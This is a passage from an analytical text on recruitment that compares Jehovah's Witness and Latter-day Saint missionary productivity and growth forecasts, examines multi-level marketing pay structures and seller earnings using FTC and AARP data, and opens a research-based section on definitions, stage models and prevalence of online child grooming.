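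|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1.096 billion | 303,000 (five-year average) | 3,600 |
| 2019 | 2.089 billion | 303,866 | 6,900 |
| 2023 | 1.791 billion | 269,517 | 6,600 |

Stark and Iannaccone estimated about 3,300 hours per baptism in the years before they wrote. The 1994 figure in the table is higher partly because it is a single year's hours divided by an average that includes earlier years. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, one baptism took nearly two years of full-time work in 1994 and almost three and a half in 2019. The series probably can't continue, because Fortune (2023) reported a change in the practice of recording hours, and the 2025 totals no longer include them.

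Converting an outsider takes more hours than the average per baptism, because the baptisms include members' own children. The Witnesses' count of Bible studies also includes parents teaching their unbaptised children, according to Sizzltek's *Jehovah's Witnesses by country*. The annual totals don't show how many of the newly baptised grew up in the movement. If a third did, each outside convert in 2019 would have taken about 10,300 hours.

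Between 1990 and 1994 the Witnesses baptised 1.25 million people, but the average number of active members rose by only 849,000. Allowing for deaths and departures, Witnesses spent around 5,300 hours preaching for each member added in 1994.

The reported hours are uncertain. Members count their own, and those who regularly fall below the average lose respect in the congregation, so they have a reason to round up. But the reports probably leave out time spent just being a good friend or workmate. The sociologist James Beckford found in the 1970s that most of the British Witnesses he studied had first met the movement through a relative, friend or workmate. The total therefore doesn't show how many hours of knocking on doors it takes to convert a stranger.

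The same amount of preaching also does not reliably produce the same number of converts. Many Witnesses expected the world to end in 1975. Stark and Iannaccone's American figures imply that total preaching hours fell by about 22% between 1975 and 1978, while baptisms fell by 75%, from 81,588 to 20,471, so the hours per baptism roughly tripled. The recruiters were largely the same people using the same methods, but their most urgent argument had failed when 1975 passed.

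Latter-day Saint missionaries have also become less productive, though the latest figures show some recovery. Stewart (2022), in *The End of Growth?*, reports that converts per missionary fell from 7.1–8 a year in the 1980s to 3.4–3.7 in 2015–2019. Figures in LDS Living (2026) give 4.2 for 2024 and 4.9 for 2025, when the number of converts rose by 25% and the number of missionaries by 6%.

Assuming a missionary works 50 hours a week, the 2025 rate comes to about 530 hours per convert. That is less than a tenth of the Witnesses' figure for 2023, but the Latter-day Saint hours leave out the time ordinary members spend befriending people, while the Witness hours include preaching by the whole active membership. Witnesses also discourage newcomers from formally joining until they have been involved for a year or two. Poulsen recalls that missionaries in Santa Maria commonly found and baptised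 a convert within six weeks.

Quick baptisms can be a poor guide to lasting membership. Stewart reports that the church's nominal membership in Latin America grew by 2.8 million between 1999 and 2018, while its number of congregations fell by 109.

### Why missionaries still knock on doors

Cold calling wins few converts for the hours spent, but volunteers do it, so it costs the Witnesses' organisation very little money. In 1992, by Stark and Iannaccone's figures, the organisation had nearly 3.3 million active members outside the United States and spent $45 million on their work, or about $14 each. Protestant churches in the United States and Canada spent more than $2 billion on 41,142 overseas missionaries, close to $49,000 each. A group that had to pay its recruiters would have stopped calling at most doors long ago. Even the Witnesses' low yield adds up. In the mid-1990s, 14 Witnesses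 working for a year produced one baptism, enough to add about 7% to the membership before losses.

Calling on strangers also reaches people outside members' own networks, which matters because members of a close group tend to spend more and more of their time with one another until they have few outside friends to invite. A single success can open up a new network, as Pratt's conversion did. Repeated visits can turn a stranger into a friend. Stark and Iannaccone suspect that this works best with people who have few other ties, and point out that Beckford's converts tended to be in their late thirties and forties, older than most groups' recruits. But the number of new people to approach is limited. When Stewart surveyed two Eastern European capitals in 1999, over 70% of respondents said that Witnesses had approached them, often several times, compared with 2% to 4% for Latter-day Saints.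 Where coverage is that thorough, Witnesses must spend many of their hours on people who have already said no.

Commitment escalation may also affect the missionaries themselves. Stark thinks a mission may do more to strengthen their commitment than to win converts. Latter-day Saint teenagers spend years preparing, often in classes before school. They then leave home at an age when many young people begin to doubt, and have to explain and defend their religion every day. If they win a convert, Stark argues, the success confirms their own belief and makes them feel that lapsing would let that person down. He also thinks returned missionaries make better recruiters among their friends and colleagues later in life.

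Witness children begin preaching in their teens. Stark and Iannaccone believe that rejection at the door drives some out of the movement but binds most closer to it. About two-thirds of the children over 16 in Beckford's study were still active members, and in American surveys 47 of the 67 people who had been Witnesses at 16 still were. These retention rates fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because there is no comparison with equally devout young people who didn't preach. The Latter-day Saint evidence has the same problem, since a nineteen-year-old who is already losing faith is less likely to volunteer for two years of knocking on doors.

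## How fast new religions grow and why most stay small

A religion's yearly growth is the number of births and converts minus the number of deaths and departures. For 2025, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) reported 91,835 new children on its rolls and 385,490 converts, a total of 477,325 people. Membership rose by only 377,431, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS Church sees a record rise in converts* (2026), because the church also lost about 100,000 members to death, resignation or church discipline. The net gain was just under 2.2% of the 17.5 million members at the start of the year.

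Growth compounds because new members also have children and bring in friends. A group of N people that grows by a fraction g each decade will have N × (1 + g)^t people after t decades. *Testing Stark's Thesis*, a conference paper from BYU Studies, cites Rodney Stark's figure for the Latter-day Saints, an average of 44% a decade between 1840 and 1980, or about 3.7% a year. At this rate, a group of 100 would gain about four people in its first year and double every 19 years. It would have about 620 members after 50 years and 3,800 after a century. Growing to a million, a 10,000-fold increase, would take log 10,000 ÷ log 1.44 ≈ 25 decades, or about 250 years.

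### Counting the small groups

A group that starts with 20 people and grows at the average Latter-day Saint rate will still have fewer than 500 members after 85 years. Most groups probably do much worse. Stark began working on a theory of why new religions succeed after noticing that nearly every case study described a group that had failed or soon would. Even when the Unification Church was notorious in Britain, it had fewer than 150 members there by Barker's count.

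The exact share of new religions that stay under a few hundred members is hard to determine because most sources count groups, not members. *The Development of American Religion* counts more than 2,000 separate religious organisations in the United States. Over 1,000 are Christian denominations, which hold the overwhelming majority of active believers. The other organisations share the small minority that remains, and some of them belong to old faiths such as Judaism. *Religion and Religious Affiliation* notes that Gordon Melton's *Encyclopedia of American Religions* covers more than 1,500 movements, but Pitchford and colleagues point out that many of its entries amount to little more than one person and some writings. They knew of only two substantial datasets comparing such groups, both limited to the United States and short on detail.

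Official lists have a different bias, toward groups that worried the police. In France, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les sectes* (Gest and Guyard, 1995) used the police intelligence service's warning signs, which included mental destabilisation and exorbitant demands for money. Its list of 172 movements came mainly from that service's files, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 50831*. A harmless circle of thirty people had little chance of appearing on it. Directories also miss groups that dissolved before anyone wrote about them. Most new religions therefore very likely stay below a few hundred members, but any precise percentage would be a guess.

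Leaders often adjust their aims to a group's size. Pitchford and colleagues describe groups that set out to become very large and later presented themselves as a chosen few. That change might cause a group to stop growing, or it might be an excuse for having already stopped. To tell which came first, researchers need dated membership records, which many case studies lack.

### Latter-day Saint membership since 1830

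The Latter-day Saints have unusually complete records. The figures below come from Stark up to 1995, from Stewart for 2019 and from the church for 2025.

| Year | Members | Growth per decade since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1830 (December) | 280 | – |
| 1840 | 16,865 | 60-fold |
| 1850 | 51,839 | 207% |
| 1860 | 61,082 | 18% |
| 1880 | 133,628 | 48% |
| 1900 | 283,765 | 46% |
| 1920 | 525,987 | 36% |
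| 1940 | 862,664 | 28% |
| 1960 | 1,693,180 | 40% |
| 1980 | 4,639,822 | 66% |
| 1995 | 9,439,000 | 61% |
| 2019 | 16,565,036 | 26% |
| 2025 | 17,887,212 | 14% |

The British mission accounts for all of the Latter-day Saints' growth in the 1840s. In 1844 a mob in Illinois killed the church's founder, Joseph Smith, and several rivals led groups of his followers away. Missionaries had been working in Britain since 1837. The church had 3,626 members there in 1840 and 30,747 in 1850, when six in ten Latter-day Saints lived in Britain. Another 9,437 British members had emigrated to America by then. Stark subtracts the members in Britain and the emigrants from the total and finds that the rest of the church shrank from 12,948 to 11,655 over the decade. His estimate is rough because it leaves out emigrants' deaths, departures from the church and children born in America, but the mission's contribution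 is too large for these omissions to matter much.

Britain's industrial towns were full of poor people, and most churches there charged pew rents that the poor could not afford, but seats in Latter-day Saint halls were free. The church also chartered ships for converts who wanted to emigrate, and from 1849 a church fund lent them the fare. Many therefore joined expecting a new life in a country with cheap land and schools, although Stark thinks few were cynical about it. British membership peaked at about 32,000 in the early 1850s and had fallen to 2,770 by 1890, as converts left for Utah and fewer replaced them.

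A single exceptional decade can noticeably raise a long-run average. Stark's membership table implies compound growth of 49% a decade from 1840 to 1980, but only 41% from 1850 to 1980. The usual figure is 44%.

### The forecasts of 1984 and 1996

In 1984 Stark projected the LDS Church's membership from 1980 to 2080. Growth of 30% a decade, less than half the actual rate of the previous three decades, would produce about 64 million members. Growth of 50% a decade would produce 267 million, the figure that LDS Living and many church members remembered. He concluded that the church was becoming the first major new faith since Islam. When he checked the projection in 1996, membership was almost a million above his higher estimate for that point.

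The same year, two other researchers, Bennion and Young, forecast between 36.4 million and 121 million members by 2020. The church had 16.7 million at the end of 2020, Stewart reports. The low forecast, more than twice that number, assumed growth of 5.2% a year from 1990, but the actual rate was 2.56%. Bennion and Young had noticed that in the early 1990s growth dropped by at least half in every region except Africa. They wondered whether this was the start of a decline, but used the growth rate from those years as the lower limit of their forecast.

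Stark's low projection has held up better than its reputation. It implies 15.1 million members at the end of 2025, almost 3 million fewer than the church reported. Membership is ahead of the projection because it grew fast before 1995, but the lead is shrinking. If growth returns to the 1.6% a year of 2009–2019, membership will fall below the projection in the early 2040s. If it continues at the 2025 rate, membership will reach about 58 million in 2080. According to LDS Living, Stark later wished he had predicted only that the church would become a large religious group with a significant following around the world.

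### Why growth slowed

Births account for part of the slowdown. Stewart reports that the church added between 20.6 and 24.1 children a year per 1,000 members in the 1970s and 5.69 in 2019. Based on the 2025 figures, the rate is now about 5.1. Fewer of these children also stay in the church. Of American teenagers who called themselves Latter-day Saints in 2002, 61% still did ten years later. That was a higher share than among Catholics or Protestants, but with smaller families it was not enough to replace the older generation.

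Stewart mainly criticises how the church handles converts. In the late twentieth century only about half of American converts and a quarter of those abroad were attending services a year after baptism. The official teaching programme allowed about two weeks from first meeting to baptism, and missionaries were under pressure to meet monthly targets. Missionaries got credit for baptisms and then went home, leaving local congregations to deal with converts who stopped attending. Members who had befriended several such converts grew wary of the next one and reluctant to introduce their own friends to the missionaries. Some missions in Latin America and the Philippines reportedly kept far more converts after they began requiring six weeks' attendance before baptism. Stewart gives no figures for these trials, and much of his account rests on manuals, interviews and his own time as a missionary,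 so his explanation of why converts leave early is more convincing than his evidence of how many do.

Conditions outside the church also worsened. By Stewart's count, fifty countries, home to 42% of the world's people, banned or severely restricted missionary work in 2019. He doubts these obstacles explain the slowdown, because other missionary churches faced them too and, in his view, grew faster.

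Recruitment has recovered since Stewart wrote. The church baptised 385,490 converts in 2025, beating the previous record of 330,877, set in 1990. But the church was much smaller then and baptised 43 converts for every 1,000 members, compared with 22 in 2025. Matt Martinich, an independent researcher who tracks the church's growth, told The Salt Lake Tribune that he saw no major change in missionary tactics and thought people had become more receptive.

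The membership rolls alone can't show how many of the new converts will stay. In 2025 the church recorded losses, including deaths and resignations, of under six per 1,000 members, which is below the world's rate for deaths alone. Members who drift away stay on the rolls, and Stewart notes that the church keeps the records of people it cannot find until they would be 110. Censuses and surveys find about 90% as many members as the church claims in the United States, but only 28% as many elsewhere. The number of congregations is a better guide to active membership, and it rose by 1.2% in 2025. The number of stakes, which are groups of congregations that need a minimum number of active men, rose by 2.4%. Stewart had expected congregations and active membership to grow by less than 1% a year in the medium term. One year of faster growth doesn't refute his forecast, but it is a reason to treat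 it with the same caution as Stark's.

### Jehovah's Witnesses, Adventists and national ceilings

Jehovah's Witnesses count only members who regularly preach, so their totals leave out most children and everyone who has stopped taking part. Stark and Iannaccone report that there were 7.7 Latter-day Saints on the rolls for every active Witness in 1945 and 1.9 in 1994. The ratio was 2.0 in 2019, so the Witnesses have not gained on the Latter-day Saints in official totals since the mid-1990s. Stewart's claim that they have pulled far ahead holds only for active members. The number of active Witnesses grew by 2.3% a year between 1995 and 2019, while the number of Latter-day Saint congregations grew by less than 1% a year from 2000.

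Seventh-day Adventists, another American church that expects Christ's return, had 21.4 million members in 2019, and 9.5 million of them attended in an average week. They baptised more than 619,000 people in Africa that year, nearly as many as the entire Latter-day Saint membership there.

The failed prophecy of 1975, which the Witnesses' leaders had never officially endorsed, interrupted the movement's growth. Active membership rose by 49% in the five years to 1975, by 5% in the next five and by 32% in the five after that. The slowdown looks smaller over whole decades. In Stark and Iannaccone's series, membership grew by 63% in the 1960s, 57% in the 1970s and 77% in the 1980s. The prophecy seems to have attracted many people before 1975 who would otherwise have joined later or not at all, and the disappointment afterwards roughly cancelled that gain.

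A different limit may apply within each country. The sociologist David Voas found that the Witnesses' growth rate falls as their share of a country's population rises. Cragun and Lawson (2010), in *The Secular Transition*, say he called this limit a carrying capacity, a term from biology for the number of animals that a piece of land can support. The usual equation for growth under such a limit is rN(1 − N/K), where N is the present membership, r the growth rate when the group is tiny, and K the capacity. If r is 5% a year and K is 100,000, a group of 10,000 grows by 4.5% and a group of 90,000 by only 0.5%. While a group is far below its capacity, its growth is almost indistinguishable from unlimited compound growth, so Stark could not have told from fifteen good years which kind he was seeing.

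Voas's pattern could also arise without a fixed capacity. A congregation that gains 1,000 people every year grows by 10% when it has 10,000 members and by 1% when it has 100,000, even if it never runs out of willing recruits. Capacity can change, too. After the Soviet Union collapsed and the Witnesses could preach openly there, their membership grew by about 30% a year.

Cragun and Lawson object that Voas left out differences between countries that affect the demand for religion. They compared all three churches country by country and included places where a church had never grown, because leaving those out would have hidden what prevented growth. A church's existing momentum in a country and the country's level of economic development were among the strongest predictors of growth. Growth tended to be slower in richer, better-educated countries. Stark had expected the opposite, that the Latter-day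 Saints would do best where older churches had lost influence.

### Stark's ten propositions

Stark (1996), in *Why religious movements succeed or fail*, enlarged an earlier theory about new religions to cover all religious movements. It has ten propositions. Other things being equal, a movement will succeed to the extent that:

1. its beliefs keep much of the religious culture that possible converts already have;
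2. its doctrines make no claims that events can disprove;
3. it is strict, but not too strict;
4. its leaders have enough authority, and members accept that authority as legitimate;
5. it has many motivated volunteers, including people willing to seek converts;
6. its members have enough children to replace those who die;
7. the established local religions are weak and the state leaves newcomers alone;
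8. members have strong ties to one another but still make friends outside;
9. it stays strict as it grows;
10. it raises its children to stay and to accept its rules.

The proposition about religious culture is that people's knowledge of their own religion is an investment they prefer to keep. A Christian who becomes a Latter-day Saint keeps the Bible and adds the Book of Mormon, while one who joins Hare Krishna has to replace the Bible with Hindu scripture. Stark tested the idea by comparing Latter-day Saints with the Witnesses, whose teaching departs less from ordinary Christianity. As he predicted, Witnesses outnumbered Latter-day Saints in Europe, by 3.4 to 1. But in Latin America, Latter-day Saints outnumbered Witnesses by 2.3 to 1. Stark replied that many Latin American Catholics had little Christian culture to lose, and that the Book of Mormon gave them a sacred history of their own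 continent. This may be true, but it lets the proposition fit either result. He also seems to have compared everyone on the Latter-day Saint rolls with active Witnesses only. If 28% of those on the rolls considered themselves Latter-day Saints, as in the later figures for countries outside the United States, the Latin American ratio would fall to about 0.6 to 1, which is consistent with his prediction.

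Strictness filters out half-hearted members, but too much of it can bring isolation or persecution. The Latter-day Saints faced that danger in the 1880s, when the federal government was prosecuting men with several wives. The church banned new plural marriages in 1890 and kept growing. Stark's proposition includes no scale for strictness, however, so it is easy to decide that a group was too strict once it has failed.

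The proposition about volunteers is easier to test. In 1996 two sociologists called the number of missionaries the best single predictor of Latter-day Saint conversions. In 2012 the church lowered the minimum age for missionaries and their number jumped, but Stewart reports no sustained increase in baptisms. Extra volunteers seem to help only if more people are ready to listen or the volunteers use their time well.

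Weak local religion also did not reliably help new religions grow. In the early 1990s, Latter-day Saints were more numerous in Canadian cities and American states where more people had no religion, with correlations of 0.60 for the cities and 0.65 for the states (Stark left out Utah and Idaho). Yet in Europe, where the older churches had been declining for decades, the Latter-day Saints had 255 fewer congregations in 2018 than in 1999. People who have left a church may be looking for another one, or they may have lost interest in religion altogether.

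*Testing Stark's Thesis* applies the ten propositions to both churches. It rates them about even on six, and gives the Latter-day Saints the advantage on three and the Witnesses on one. A simple tally would have favored the Latter-day Saints, but the paper cites estimates for 2000 of 13 million Witnesses and 11 million Latter-day Saints, even though the Witnesses had started some forty years later.

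The theory's propositions have no weights and yield no growth rate, so the failed forecasts do not refute it outright. Stark made his projections by extending past growth. But he thought the Latter-day Saints met the theory's conditions well in the mid-1990s, and their growth then fell from about 60% a decade to 26%. Two of the propositions help explain the slowdown, since births declined and fewer children stayed. The theory does much less to explain why converts drop out within weeks of baptism, or the sudden recovery of 2025. To test it properly, researchers would have to rate many young groups on all ten conditions before knowing which would grow, including those that never grew beyond a few dozen people. In 2001, Pitchford and colleagues, including Stark, asked field researchers to start collecting comparable records of this kind.

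## Multi-level marketing among friends and family

Some companies also grow through their members' friends. In multi-level marketing (MLM), companies such as Amway, Avon and Herbalife sell products through independent sellers, who earn money from their own customers and from the purchases of people they recruit. The companies keep payment records, so regulators can check how many recruits received the income recruiters described.

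### Uplines, downlines and pay

Suppose Maria joins a company that sells her products at 20% below the retail price. To qualify for commissions, she has to spend $200 on them every month. If she resells them all at the retail price, for a total of $250, she makes $50. The company also pays her 10% of what her own recruits spend and 5% of what their recruits spend. If she recruits five people, each of them recruits five more, and everyone spends the monthly minimum, Maria receives $100 a month for the first five and $250 for the other 25. These 30 people are her downline. The person who recruited her and everyone above that person are her upline.

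Maria would have to sell $1,750 worth of products a month to make the same $350 from sales. She also earns her commissions whether or not anyone in her downline resells anything. But the 25 people at the bottom have no downline. They can make $50 each by reselling their stock, and if they can't sell it, they have spent $200 on products they may not want. They make up 81% of the group of 31, and adding another complete layer of recruits would still leave 80% of sellers at the bottom.

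Real pay plans are more complicated. *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements* (Hudson, Dickey and colleagues, 2024), a staff report for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes ranks with names such as "gold" and "triple diamond". Sellers usually reach a rank through some combination of sales and recruitment, and in some companies they drop to a lower rank if they miss the target in a later month. The monthly minimum can be much higher than Maria's. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) against Forever Living, which sells aloe products, a new seller had to buy or sell about $556 worth of products a month, after discounts, to earn anything from a downline.

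A plan that needs five recruits per seller runs out of people quickly. In a town of 20,000 adults, starting with one seller, it would grow like this:

| Round | New sellers | Sellers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | 125 | 156 |
| 4 | 625 | 781 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,906 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 19,531 |

If each round of recruiting takes a month, nearly every adult in town is a seller after six months. The 15,625 newest sellers then need 78,125 recruits, but only 469 adults are left.

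Real recruitment would stall earlier because most people never join. *AARP Study of Multilevel Marketing* (DeLiema, Shadel and colleagues, 2018) found that 7.7% of American adults had ever sold for an MLM company. At that rate, only 1,540 people in this town would ever join, so recruitment would fail during the fifth round. Expanding to other towns only delays the problem. Each seller has at most one recruiter, so sellers can't average more than one recruit each, however large the company grows.

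The amount customers spend also limits what sellers can earn. Hudson and colleagues cite a 1975 FTC case against Koscot, a cosmetics company that had suggested 400,000 "beauty advisors" could each earn over $8,000 a year. Koscot would have needed annual sales of $8.6 billion, at a time when all companies together sold $5.1 billion of such products.

### Selling to people who trust you

A new seller often starts by listing everyone she knows. DeLiema and colleagues held focus groups with 51 current and former sellers, who reported that many companies advise approaching friends and relatives first. The researchers then screened about 7,900 members of a nationally representative online panel and surveyed 601 people who had sold for an MLM company and 415 who never had. A friend had recruited 34% of the sellers to their first company, and a relative 12%. Like the figures for religious recruits,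 these are percentages of the people who joined, not of everyone invited to join.

The first invitation can be vague. The FTC's complaint against Amway and two training groups run by its affiliates alleges that recruiters often left out Amway's name (Truth in Advertising, *FTC Takes Decisive Action Against Amway*, 2026). They allegedly offered prospects a chance to learn from a mentor who had made enough money to stop working in their 20s or 30s. Boonville's recruiters had similarly kept quiet about the Unification Church.

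A friend of Maria's may know nothing about the company but have trusted Maria for years. This trust is a poor guide to the business, because Maria may have joined only recently and may not have seen the figures herself. In the AARP survey, 47% of sellers had not received the company's pay plan before joining, and only 40% received a statement of what its sellers earned.

Refusing a friend is also harder than refusing a stranger. Buying a jar of cream may seem easier than having an awkward conversation. Chris MacDonald, who teaches business ethics, says in AARP's *Advice for Job Seekers Tempted by Multilevel Marketing Offers* that a friend who makes a business proposal can expect a businesslike answer, including a plain "No, thank you". Friends who don't want to say no may avoid the seller instead. One woman in the article hid a friend's posts for 30 days to get a break from the advertisements.

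Maria can ask each friend only so many times, and her recruits know many of the same people, so their lists overlap with hers. She may run out of people to ask long before she and her recruits have reached everyone in town. The company loses little if a friendship suffers, and it can replace Maria with a seller who has a fresh list. The most common reason people gave for leaving, mentioned by 39%, was that they found it awkward to pitch to friends and family. Disappointing earnings were a reason for 36%, and 35% didn't like selling all the time.

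### How many sign up and how many stay

DeLiema and colleagues also asked the 415 people who had never sold for an MLM company whether anyone had tried to recruit them. Of these, 180, or 43%, had been approached and had declined. Since 92.3% of adults had never joined, about 40% of all adults had turned down every approach. The other 7.7% had joined. If all the joiners had also been approached, roughly 16% of adults who were ever approached eventually joined a company.

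This is far above the missionaries' 0.1% success rate at strangers' doors, but the missionaries counted each contact, while the survey covers a lifetime of approaches by any number of sellers from any company. Someone who refused four friends and said yes to the fifth counts as a success in the survey. People may also have forgotten brief approaches they turned down, which would make the rate look too high. Joining an MLM company is also a much smaller commitment than changing religion.

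The 180 people who declined may have listened because the seller was a friend, but they often saw weaknesses in the offer. Sixty percent believed the business was a scam, 54% disliked selling, 42% thought the commissions mostly benefited people at the top, and 27% thought the market was already saturated.

Most sellers recruit few people who bring in money. The FTC analysed Forever Living's own records for 22,238 Americans who bought or sold products or recruited someone in 2023. Only 7% received any income from their downline's purchases or sales, and only 250 people, or 1.1%, received at least $100 from their downline every month. Another 10.6% earned commissions only from customers who bought online, and 82.4% received nothing from the company. Some people without downline income may have had recruits but missed the monthly minimum, so these figures don't give the exact number of recruits.

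Turnover is high, though figures disagree on how high. In the AARP survey, 44% of sellers had worked for under a year. One company claims on its website, which Hudson and colleagues reproduce, that its retention rate is more than triple an "industry average" of 15–20%. If that average is correct and annual, 80–85% of sellers leave each year. The company gave no source and had an obvious interest in making its competitors look bad. But the survey may understate turnover, because it may miss people who signed up, did very little and later didn't think of themselves as sellers. Even if only 44% leave each year, a company with 100,000 sellers has to find 44,000 new ones annually to stay the same size.

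### What sellers earned

Of the 601 sellers in the AARP survey, 47% said they had lost money, 27% had broken even and 25% had made a profit. Most of the reported losses were under $5,000 (41% of the whole sample), and about 1% of the sample had lost more than $10,000. Only three people reported profits of $100,000 or more, and one of them said he had founded the organisation. Sellers answered from memory, sometimes about work done decades earlier, and the figures don't include the value of their time, which averaged 13 hours a week.

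Hudson and colleagues used the companies' own figures. FTC staff knew of more than 600 MLM companies, but in 2022 only 79 had an income statement on their websites. When staff checked again in February 2023, they found 70 statements with usable data. Most left out some of the people who had earned little or nothing, and most ignored sellers' expenses.

Readers sometimes had to calculate how many sellers an average left out. One company gave an average annual income of $1,434 for "active" sellers and said in its notes that the average for all sellers was $834. If inactive sellers received nothing, 58% of sellers were active (834 ÷ 1,434) and the other 42% had no income.

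For 27 companies, the staff could calculate the share of sellers who had no income. It ranged from 3.6% to 90%, and was over half at 17 of them. For 33 companies, they could estimate the share who received $1,000 or less in the year, usually before expenses. That share was over half at 32 of them. Many statements don't make clear whether they include profits from reselling products, so some people may have earned more than the figures suggest. The 70 companies are also not a random sample, because each chose to publish its figures.

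The FTC's later cases draw on internal records. It alleged that 71.7% of new Forever Living sellers received no income from the company in their first year, and that after two years more than 89% had not recovered their starting cost of over $300 from company payments. Truth in Advertising, citing the complaint against Amway, reports that the median bonus there in 2023 was $139 before expenses and that about 0.7% of more than 241,000 sellers received $40,000 or more. Amway's own sellers bought over three-quarters of the products it sold in the United States. A senior executive wrote in 2019 that for new sellers, selling to customers was "not rewarded, not taught by leaders and difficult".

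Amway and the two training groups agreed in September 2026 to pay $225 million, the largest sum the FTC has recovered from an MLM company. A proposed order in an earlier case against IM Mastery Academy, which sold financial trading courses through an MLM plan, included a judgment of $795.8 million, according to *FTC Updates* (2026). The defendants' surrendered assets would cover only part of that judgment.

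In January 2025 the FTC proposed a rule on MLM earnings claims that would make it easier to win refunds and civil penalties. The rule was still pending in mid-2026, according to *FTC Financial Deception Enforcement and Rulemaking Post-AMG Capital* (Faye and Zhang, 2026). Gum (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, accepts that deception is a legitimate concern but argues that the FTC's cost-benefit analysis was badly flawed and that the rule would burden honest companies.

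### The industry's reply

The industry replies that many people join for discounts or a little extra money, so low earnings are not a sign of failure. The Direct Selling Association's *Direct Selling in the United States* (2023) counts 6.7 million Americans who were building a direct-selling business in 2022. Hudson and colleagues point out that another 7.9 million had signed seller agreements, but the association classes them as discount buyers. If that classification is right, more than half of the people who signed up were not trying to earn anything.

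The AARP survey's results were very different. Among sellers, 43% gave discounts as a reason for joining, but only 9% gave them as the sole reason. The other 91% hoped to make money. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers asked people whether they had worked as sellers, and someone who signed up only to buy cheap vitamins might have answered no. But Hudson and colleagues ask why such people would sign a seller's agreement when 33.1 million others had joined as "preferred customers". At Forever Living, at least 16,471 of some 19,000 preferred customers became sellers between January 2020 and October 2022, which suggests that few were interested only in the products.

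The claim about small sums is stronger. Two-thirds of AARP's sellers had invested less than $1,000 in total, and 57% did not feel the company had misled them about their chances. In the Direct Selling Association's *2019 National Salesforce Study Report* (2019), 79% of representatives said the experience had met or exceeded their expectations. But that survey covered current sellers, and disappointed sellers tend to leave. Only 15% of AARP's respondents were still selling, and 65% of all respondents said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not join the same company again. A modest goal also doesn't excuse an exaggerated promise, because a person who wants $100 a month still needs to know that most sellers receive less.

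### How far MLM resembles a high-demand group

Commitment can escalate in an MLM company much as it did at Boonville. A seller buys a starter pack, then a monthly order, then tickets to training events, and may have to keep buying to hold a rank. One seller told the FTC about weekly meetings at $5 to $10, quarterly conferences at about $100 plus travel, a subscription to the team's audio recordings, and books on personal development.

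Sellers also learn to blame themselves for poor results. Of the 70 income statements, 64 attributed success to individual effort or to qualities such as hard work, diligence or leadership. One reader objected, in a comment on an FTC (2024) consumer alert about the review, that people succeed if they are coachable, follow the system and "do the work". A struggling seller who believes this may buy another course instead of questioning the business. She may also find it hard to admit doubts to a sister she has just recruited.

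The number of hours sellers worked was a poor predictor of whether they made a profit. In the AARP survey, people who made between $10,000 and $24,999 had worked an average of 23 hours a week, while the very few who lost that much had worked 21. Longer hours went with larger profits among sellers who made money and with larger losses among those who lost it.

The resemblance is much weaker for leaving. Most sellers can stop by not placing the next order, and they keep their homes, families and other jobs. Members who leave a high-demand group may lose some or all of these. Sellers are also rarely isolated, because a seller who cut off outside friends would lose her customers and her best source of recruits.

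A minority of sellers may become more deeply involved. Amway advertises "meaningful connections" along with income, and says these matter more when loneliness is widespread. Someone who has made most of her friends at weekly meetings has more to lose by quitting than someone who sells a few products to colleagues. But 44% of the sellers in AARP's study had worked for less than a year, so such ties evidently don't keep a large share of recruits for long.

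## Online grooming of children

In online grooming, an adult builds a relationship with a child over the internet in order to abuse the child sexually. Unlike a recruit to a church or sales company, the child is not asked to join anything and cannot consent. But the evidence has a similar gap, because researchers know a good deal about relationships that ended in abuse and very little about contacts that did not lead to it.

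*Cybergrooming Victimization Among Young People* (Schittenhelm, Kops and colleagues, 2024) finds four elements in most definitions of online grooming: the target is a minor, the contact is digital, the purpose is sexual, and the two people form some kind of relationship. By this definition, a single obscene message from a stranger is a sexual solicitation but not grooming. Surveys often count both, which is one reason their results differ so much.

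### Stage models

Researchers of online offending have mostly used models of abuse by adults who met children in person, according to *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats* (Australian Institute of Criminology, 2021). One frequently cited online model, from O'Connell's *A typology of cybersexploitation and online grooming practices* (2003), has five stages in a fixed order: forming a friendship, deepening it into a relationship, assessing the risk of discovery, making the relationship exclusive, and introducing sexual themes.

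A groomer selects a child, gains the child's trust, weakens other people's influence, gets the child to keep the relationship secret and escalates towards abuse. The Unification Church's workshops also used isolation and gradual escalation. But the church hid its name from recruits, whereas a groomer needs to hide the whole relationship from everyone around the child. *Why They Speak Up (or Don’t)* explains that a child may keep the secret out of loyalty to what seems a special bond, or out of fear of what the adult will do. Either feeling also makes it harder for the child to leave the relationship.

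Later research supports these elements better than it supports a fixed order. Some researchers who looked for O'Connell's five stages did not always find all of them, and others described a cycle in which offenders return to earlier steps. Schittenhelm and her co-authors argue that grooming and abuse can't be separated into successive stages, because an adult may keep manipulating a child after the abuse has begun. Grooming can last from days to years, according to *A Preventive Intervention to Reduce Risk of Online Grooming Among Adolescents* (Calvete, Orue and Gámez-Guadix, 2022). A parent who expects a long friendship before anything sexual happens could therefore miss a case that moves fast.

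A stage model based on completed cases has the same weakness as Lofland and Stark's seven conditions, because it can't show how many other children went through the early stages and then stopped replying.

### How many children experience it

In *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US*, Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2022) surveyed 2,639 Americans aged 18 to 28 about events before they turned 18. Schittenhelm and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, including 20 with data from Spain and six with data from Germany. In *Prevalence estimates and nature of online child sexual exploitation and abuse*, Fry, Krzeczkowska and colleagues (2025) pooled surveys from 57 countries.

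| Source | What counted | Period | Share of young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finkelhor and colleagues | Unwanted sexual talk, questions or requests online, from anyone | Before age 18 | 22.5% |
| Finkelhor and colleagues | Grooming by an adult | Before age 18 | 5.4% |
| Schittenhelm and colleagues, 13 studies | Grooming, variously defined | Varied | 5.4–31.1% |
| Fry and colleagues, 50 studies | Online solicitation by adults or other young people | Past year | 12.5% |

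Most solicitations in the American survey were brief. In about 75% of them, the young person never learned much about the sender. Finkelhor and his co-authors left these anonymous approaches out of the grooming figure and counted only senders the young person could identify as adults.

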